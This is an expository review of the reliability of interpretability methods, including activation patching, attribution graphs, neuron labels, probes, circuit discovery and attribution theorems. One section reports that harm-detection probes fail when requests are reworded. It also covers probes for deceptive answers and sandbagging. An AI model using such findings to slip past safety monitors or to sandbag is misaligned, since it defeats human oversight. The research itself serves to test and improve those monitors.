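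The underlying disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues argue that activations nearly always vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a mixed direction reflects how the network represents things. On this view, the MLP block may contain two copies of a signal that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs. They also admit that the choice of working direction in their small example is arbitrary, since rotating the axes would make it the diagonal. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains two signals that cancel.

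Both sides can agree that patching the direction changes the output, but this doesn't establish that the model uses that direction in an ordinary run. The easiest extra check is to patch the whole component. In this case, doing so barely changed the output, and the slight change went the wrong way, which supports Makelov and colleagues' view of the MLP block.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction trained that way may only insert one particular answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

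### What attribution graphs leave out

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for drawing circuits for single prompts. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which takes the activations entering the MLP blocks and predicts the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output.

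The replacement model only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version and the original agreed on the most likely next word for 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the features fall short, so that their adjusted model exactly matches the original on the prompt they are studying. If an MLP block outputs 10 and the features account for 7, the graph gets an error node worth 3. The adjusted model then reproduces every activation and output, but only because the researchers put in the missing amounts. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph cannot show where the 3 came from. The researchers note that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They test the mechanism separately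 by perturbing a feature and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes generally agreed with the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour.

The largest omission is how the model directs its attention. The method freezes the attention weights at the values they had on the prompt, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, the model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

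The method would give little insight into the central step of the indirect-object task for the same reason. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads produce the right answer by changing where the name movers attend. With frozen attention, a graph could show that "Mary" reached the output, but not why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

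## Do explanations hold for other inputs, training runs and models?

An attribution map describes only one output of one network. Neuron labels, probes and circuits are meant to apply more widely. A researcher who writes that a neuron detects song titles expects it to do so in texts nobody has checked. Few people would be interested in a circuit in GPT-2 small if a copy trained from different random starting weights had nothing like it.

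### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four collections of text: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. They ran all 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the last layer's activations at a marker that BERT places before each sentence.

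On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one collection would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

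To see how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, and some were drawn at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A typical neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Since random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a unit of meaning in BERT.

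Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the first is the neuron's activation. Quora questions about songs lie at (5, 0), Wikipedia sentences about battles lie at (5, 9), and all other sentences have a smaller first coordinate. The neuron responds equally to songs and battles, but its top sentences are about songs in Quora and battles in Wikipedia. Each list looks coherent because its sentences come from a single cluster.

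Some patterns did hold across a whole collection of texts. For 27% of the pairs of words and neurons in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

The illusion may not affect every neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word and argued that they should behave more consistently than those in BERT. The texts that most activated each neuron also came from at least two different parts of a varied collection, which is a sensible precaution. But the paper did not study what these neurons do at lower activations, where a second function could go unnoticed. Labels for sparse autoencoder latents are also usually based on the texts that activate them most, so they need the same check.

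### Simplified networks that match until the data change

Researchers may simplify a network's activations instead of labelling its neurons, then study the simpler version and assume that it works like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. The networks had to choose the right closing bracket from 20 types when the matching bracket had opened at least ten positions earlier. Brackets in the training data were nested at most ten deep.

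The trained networks seemed to use an algorithm a person might write. The first layer computed each bracket's nesting depth, and the second attended to the most recent bracket still open. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the second layer. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each position it can attend to (the key). The researchers found the directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences, and discarded the rest. With four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. Its predictions differed considerably on new arrangements, because it failed in cases that the original got right. Someone who had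 studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handled new arrangements.

A second simplification made the head attend only to the position with the highest weight. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. It therefore overestimated the original's performance there, even though the researchers had not fitted the simplification to any data.

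The first failure makes sense if a feature can matter without varying much. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example, in which a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions of greatest variation in its representations was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard feature better than chance required at least four.

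Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that they had trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the type of prediction. The researchers suggest that the problem is worst when a network must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and milder when many local clues point to the same answer.

### Probes outside their own dataset

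Some developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two sets of questions. The probes were between 98.8% and 100% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets.

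On two other collections that contained only harmful requests, the probes flagged 0% to 31% of the requests in one and 0.4% to 43% in the other. Random guessing would have flagged half. On a new set of harmless instructions, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time. They therefore labelled most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whatever the content. One likely reason is that the harmless examples in the training data were instructions and the harmful ones were questions. A probe could separate these by their form, and would then mistake a harmful instruction for a harmless one.

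A naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts of single words and short phrases instead of a language model, could also separate the training datasets. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm. The comparison doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words, because the researchers ran the word-count classifier only on the datasets it was trained on.

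A more direct test kept the form of each harmful request and changed its content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When a language model rewrote them in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing. The low accuracy before rewriting supports this well. The rise afterwards is weaker evidence, because a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would also get the rewritten requests right.

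Three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether requests were safe. The probes' failure may therefore come from how researchers train them rather than from what the activations contain.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide some support for this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios, then tested the probes on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). The scores below give the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

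| Probe trained on role-playing data | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen with labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most. They added one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on part of the new dataset, and measured the result on the rest. A probe that used 8 to 15 of these directions did nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset. So directions that transfer exist, but finding them this way requires labelled examples, which aren't available for an unknown kind of deception.

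The method in the middle row needs no such examples. A language model read the role-playing answers at both ends of each direction, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. The researchers kept 19 directions, which closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for the insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room to improve. Like the misleading labels for BERT's neurons, the descriptions came from extreme examples in one dataset, but they had some predictive value. The evidence covers one model and one training dataset.

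### New samples and new wordings

Circuits depend on data too, because researchers average each connection's effect over a set of example sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of sentences affects the circuit. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and a task that asks for a year later than a given one.

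Their search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. They repeated the search on 100 datasets, each sampled with replacement from the original sentences. In other tests, they used new datasets of the same general kind or paraphrased the sentences. Overlap is again the fraction of connections in either circuit that appear in both.

| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs where circuit and model disagreed |
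|---|---|---|
| Resampled sentences | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased sentences | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the same sentences did more damage than paraphrasing them. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement sentences. On the agreement task, circuits in one Llama model disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of inputs, so leaving that task out would make paraphrasing look less damaging in the last row.

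The instability arises partly because a connection's measured effect varies from input to input. When the researchers patched connections in GPT-2 small exactly, instead of estimating the effects with gradients, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average. Selecting connections for the circuit then magnifies small differences. If two connections have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98 and the circuit has room for one, a slightly different sample of inputs can change which is selected, although they are almost equally important.

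Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. On the year task, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs. One would expect this if several circuits fit the evidence equally well, though Méloux and colleagues note that small samples and approximation errors can also cause instability.

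Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of this variation is avoidable and some harmless. The avoidable part comes from EAP-IG's arithmetic. The method moves the input in K small steps from an altered sentence to the original. If gₖ is the slope of the output with respect to an activation at step k, and aₖ is the activation, EAP-IG computes

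Σ gₖ · (a_K − a₀) / K

which assumes that the activation changes by the same amount at every step. Their method, CEAP, uses the actual changes:

Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and stays at 4 in the second, and the slopes are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2, whereas CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is the change that the activation caused. On four models and the same three tasks, circuits from separate samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

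Miller and colleagues found that scores for single sentences vary widely, but this variation can be harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as |1 − Q_C / Q_M|, where Q_M is the change in the model's output between the altered and original sentences and Q_C is the change in the circuit's output. If Q_M is 0.01 and Q_C is 0.21, the score is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. If Q_M is 0.8 and Q_C is 0.4, the score is only 0.5, although the difference is twice as large. The worst scores in their experiments came mostly from sentences where the model's output barely changed. This is a good reason not to compare these scores between sentences, but a circuit that misses a large effect is still unfaithful.

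Wu, Tonin and Cevher regard variation between wordings as the serious problem. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences and found that the circuits fell into groups according to the sentence's template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits overlapped substantially within each of two groups of templates but hardly at all between the groups. They also report a patch that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in another. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

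### Different circuits, one mechanism?

In that argument, circuits with few shared connections count as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that this can be a mistake. Their task was to copy a word, such as predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. With three samples of each, they extracted 75 circuits in total from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

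The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits for the same band overlapped more than circuits for different bands, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. In the largest model, even circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.39 on average.

The circuits behaved much more alike. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% to 95% on the others. Connections that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to recover almost all of this accuracy. When the researchers replaced activations at the last position with those from a sequence in another band, the model predicted the other sequence's word at least 94% of the time.

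They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules: copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. Ablation confirmed that six of the transformers used different components for each rule, and the tests correctly detected two mechanisms.

In the largest Pythia model, however, circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones, while circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. They may be right, but the circuits for common words still left out something the model needs for rare ones. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry was mostly reversed.

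The three studies disagree about the effect of wording and about what a low overlap between circuits means. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive than resampling, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that a new template can produce an almost separate circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher cite a 2025 version of Méloux and colleagues' work as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically, but the 2026 averages don't support this. However, the methods differ, and averaging over many sentences can hide differences between templates that are obvious when each sentence has its own circuit.

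The results on word frequency don't settle whether templates use different mechanisms. A new template changes the structure of a sentence, which a rare word does not, and the overlap between some templates was close to zero. The missing experiment is to run each template's circuit on sentences from the others and see whether it still works. The patch that backfired suggests that some would not, but it is a single case. Templates may also share a mechanism only in part. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that in the indirect-object task, the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals for different templates while doing the same job.

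Differences between circuits can also coincide with differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, and ranked all the connections in Gemma-2-2b by importance for each group. The rankings formed about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. If the model used one general method of addition, the order should not affect its accuracy. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to investigate unstable circuits rather than just average over them.

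Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead keep only the parts that withstand changes in the data. They run any search method on many random subsets of the examples and retain a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits. If p is the probability of deleting each example, they prove that the decision to include or exclude such a component stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

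r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. The proof holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the researchers can test only some of the subsets. On photographs unlike those used for the search, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used fewer neurons. The proof doesn't cover that improvement, because it guarantees stability only when someone edits a few examples, not when the circuit is used on a new kind of photograph or a new template.

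### Retrained copies and other models

Researchers can't run a circuit from one network inside another, because the components don't correspond. Even if two networks have the same design and training data, attention head 3 in a layer of the first has no particular relation to head 3 in the same layer of the second. Researchers therefore have to define what would count as the same finding in another network before they can ask whether a finding generalises.

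Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- function: they do the same job
- position: they sit at a similar depth
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relations: they work with the same kinds of other components
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

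Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, but agreement on the others makes it more plausible that two components are the same. Induction heads do well by this standard. They appear in models of various sizes, form at similar times and relative depths, and by definition work with an earlier head.

Trott tested the position and development of an even simpler component, a head that attends to the previous token (a word or word piece). For each head, Trott averaged the attention from each token in a sentence to the one before it. The test covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size from different random seeds and 16 snapshots per run.

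The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve of attention against training time accounted for 95% of the variation across all the runs. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest of these heads was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and position varied even more between models of different sizes.

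The timing result is solid for this component, but some of the accompanying figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The curves for models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. Larger models also have more heads, so their highest score would tend to be higher even if individual heads were no more specialised. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the test leaves out the one correspondence that Trott considers necessary.

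Other work has looked at what circuits and heads do. Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. Their own results are consistent with this. In every model except the smallest, heads with the attention pattern of induction heads were concentrated among the connections that all word frequencies shared. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who found successor heads in several model families. These heads help models continue sequences such as the days of the week.

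Circuits in the two Llama models were less stable under resampling than those in GPT-2 small, so a method that works on a small model may be less reliable on a larger one. The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed, so if autoencoders trained on two networks learn different features, that is poor evidence that the networks themselves differ.

These studies cover the different levels unevenly:

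| Explanation | Other inputs | Retrained copies | Other sizes or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron labels | Changed between datasets in BERT | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simplified networks | Diverged on new bracket sequences | Same gap on average over three seeds | Similar gaps in larger code models |
| Probes for harm or deception | Often failed on new datasets | Not tested | Probes for harm failed in all seven models |
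| Circuits | Connections varied, but copying circuits mostly worked across word frequencies | Not tested with different seeds | Similar algorithms across Pythia sizes |
| Heads that attend to the previous word | Consistent across ten stories | Consistent timing, less consistent layer | Consistent timing across four Pythia sizes |

There is least evidence on whether explanations hold when the same model is trained again. Most developers release only one trained version of each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a circuit in it results from the design and training data or from chance in that training run. Pythia is unusual because it includes models trained with several random seeds and many snapshots from training, but the models with nine seeds are tiny by current standards.

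## Proofs and exhaustive searches: when the evidence cannot settle on one explanation

Two very different circuits matched a Llama model about equally well. More data might have ruled one out, or both might have continued to fit. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large network, so researchers have turned to mathematical proofs and to networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

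### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that is both sum-complete and linear cannot safely be read as predictions of what happens when a feature changes. People often read them this way. If "income" has a positive score in a loan decision, they expect a higher income to help the applicant. If a watermark on an X-ray has a score of zero, they expect that altering it would change nothing.

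For sum-completeness, the baseline output may here be an average over a whole dataset. Linearity concerns models whose features do not interact. If

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

then feature j must get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Taken together, the two properties fix the score of feature j in such a model as fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. This number compares the output at x with the output at the baseline. It contains no information about whether the output is rising or falling at x.

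For example, let A and B be functions of a single feature t, with A(t) = t, and B(t) = 3t up to t = 1 and 4 − t after that. With a baseline of 0, an applicant at t = 2 gets a score of 2 from both, because both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the applicant's value. But if t increases to 2.1, A rises to 2.1 and B falls to 1.9, so advice to raise t would help the applicant under A but hurt them under B. B is simple enough for a network with two ReLU units to compute, as 3·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 1) for t ≥ 0.

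A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1, then returns to 0 at t = 2 and is still falling at that point. Its score there is the same as that of a function that is zero everywhere.

The proof generalises this trick. Given any behaviour in a small interval around x (rising, falling or flat) and any score, one can attach a straight line outside the interval and tilt it until the average over the baseline produces that score. This requires some of the baseline to lie outside the interval and a class of models rich enough to contain the resulting function, such as ReLU networks of moderate size.

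Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of being right about a falling one, each taken for the worst-case model of that kind. For every decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

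A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule beats guessing.

Real networks may be nothing like the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this objection with a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, x² − x is rising at x = 1, but its score there is −0.64 when the baseline is an average over the points −0.8 and 0.8.

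They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tables and three sets of small images). For each network they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but not on the images. The image test was demanding because it varied one pixel at a time, and a single pixel seldom matters much.

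Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within some range, an engineer can run the model repeatedly with random values of the feature from that range. If 40% of the values would produce a response, five runs will detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. A limit on how steep the model can be guarantees a minimum for this percentage, because the output can't jump up and back within an arbitrarily small gap. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features that change by 5%, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time.

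The theorem has limits. For linear models, the scores can be used to tell how the output responds to each feature. The gradient, which isn't sum-complete, correctly answers questions about very small changes. Knowing how training shapes a network might also make the scores reliable, although knowing only a limit on the network's steepness does not. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover features with only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but such a rule is either applied or dropped, so it lacks the small interval of values that the theorem requires.

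Most importantly, the theorem is about the model's behaviour near the input. For someone who instead wants to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, sum-complete scores at least provide a way to do so. They cause harm when people use them for advice about small changes to the input.

### Rankings that retraining reverses

Retraining the same model can change the ranking of its features even if the scores describe each trained model perfectly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the higher score first, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. Elsewhere, "complete" can mean that scores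 add up or that a circuit includes every part.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose income scores 0.4 and the debt-to-income ratio scores 0.3 in one trained model, and the scores are reversed in a second. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, but to be faithful to the second model it has to put the debt-to-income ratio first, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify it along with 304 other theorems and lemmas, and found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions in the process.

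The proof is short, so the importance of the result depends on how often its assumption holds. It holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them the same way, because every model that relies more on income then has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the debt ratio. Two training runs will rank the two features differently half the time. Real features are rarely so symmetrical, but Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their most precise formulas are for ensembles of decision trees. For neural networks, the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

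They recommend averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is small relative to its variation. If income leads by 0.01 on average and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.10, the test statistic is 0.01 / (0.10 / √25) = 0.5, well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two features tie. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a rejected applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. A ranking that is faithful to that model is still available, though it may change when the model is retrained.

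Sum-completeness and linearity can coexist, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Caraker and colleagues summarise the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that they cannot, but the theorem is about what users can infer from scores that have both.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Input scores leave out the internal computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether studying that computation leads to a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

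They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subset of the network by itself and kept those that gave the right output on all the test data. This left 85 circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates such as AND and OR, by deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The readings had to be consistent, meaning that applying a gate to the values read from one layer gave the values read from the next. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

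A small made-up network shows how two readings can both fit. Suppose it computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂ − x₁, and its output is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b):

| Inputs | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only an activation of 1 counts as "true", *a* means "x₁ and not x₂", *b* means "x₂ and not x₁", and the output is "*a* or *b*". If 0 also counts as "true", *a* means "x₁ or not x₂", *b* means "x₂ or not x₁", and the output is "not both *a* and *b*". Both accounts are correct for all four inputs, but their gates differ at every step.

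An intervention can distinguish these two readings. If we replace b on the input (0, 0) with −1, its value on (1, 0), the output stays at 0, as the first reading predicts. The second reading predicts 1.

Méloux and colleagues used such interventions in their other search, which started from the algorithm. They took a candidate formula for XOR, assigned its intermediate steps to groups of units, and replaced the activations of those units with values from a different input. They then made the corresponding replacement in the formula and compared its output with the network's. The proportion of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy. They tested only two candidate formulas but found 159 distinct assignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

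As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

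The circuit-first counts depend on a lenient standard. A subset qualified if it gave the right outputs on its own, which is close to the faithfulness criterion that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit. Their completeness criterion would probably reject many of the 85 circuits for omitting a second working route. Apart from the noise the researchers added, XOR also has only four distinct inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that used interventions.

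It is unclear whether large models have the same problem. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so a model that has to do many things with the same units may have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

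### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Starting from an algorithm is also harder in larger networks, because a step of the algorithm may not correspond to any particular group of units. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They convert the activations, replace some coordinates with those from another input, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that those coordinates hold the algorithm's corresponding variable. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and Wu disagree about, restricts φ to linear maps.

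Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that some map then aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network, provided that five conditions hold:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- every output is reachable from some activations in every layer
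- the network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order
- the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can match those activations to the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. In the reverse direction, it can return activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network's activations serve as little more than a record of the input.

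The last condition limits the theorem to networks that can already do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not. They used Pythia language models and the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had a single internal variable that recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. With a non-linear map, the interchange accuracy on held-out examples was 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a sufficiently complex map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training.

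Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. A high score from a linear map is therefore evidence of something the network learned, unlike a high score from the most flexible map. Comparison with a random network serves the same purpose for alignment maps as it does for probes. The debate about how powerful a probe should be, which was never settled, has returned in a new form, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

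The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. In one experiment, the accuracy for an algorithm that copies its first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Testing on new inputs is sensible, but new examples of the same kind are not enough, because the random language models passed a held-out test.

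The main defence left is the restriction to linear maps, which is an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this assumption by noting that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. The same paper acknowledges that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear forms. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linearly encoded concepts, so the disagreement is partly about whether those concepts have any causal effect.

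*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps exploit causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps were more likely to find such spurious routes, but maps that only rotate the coordinates failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, researchers also need to divide the network into a separate block for each one.

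### A definition of identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a common description of these cases. It defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over the queries that the explanation should answer, a set ℰ of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. A query might be "What is the output on this input if unit 7 is set to zero?" The error of an explanation e is its average over the queries:

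L(e) = average over q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

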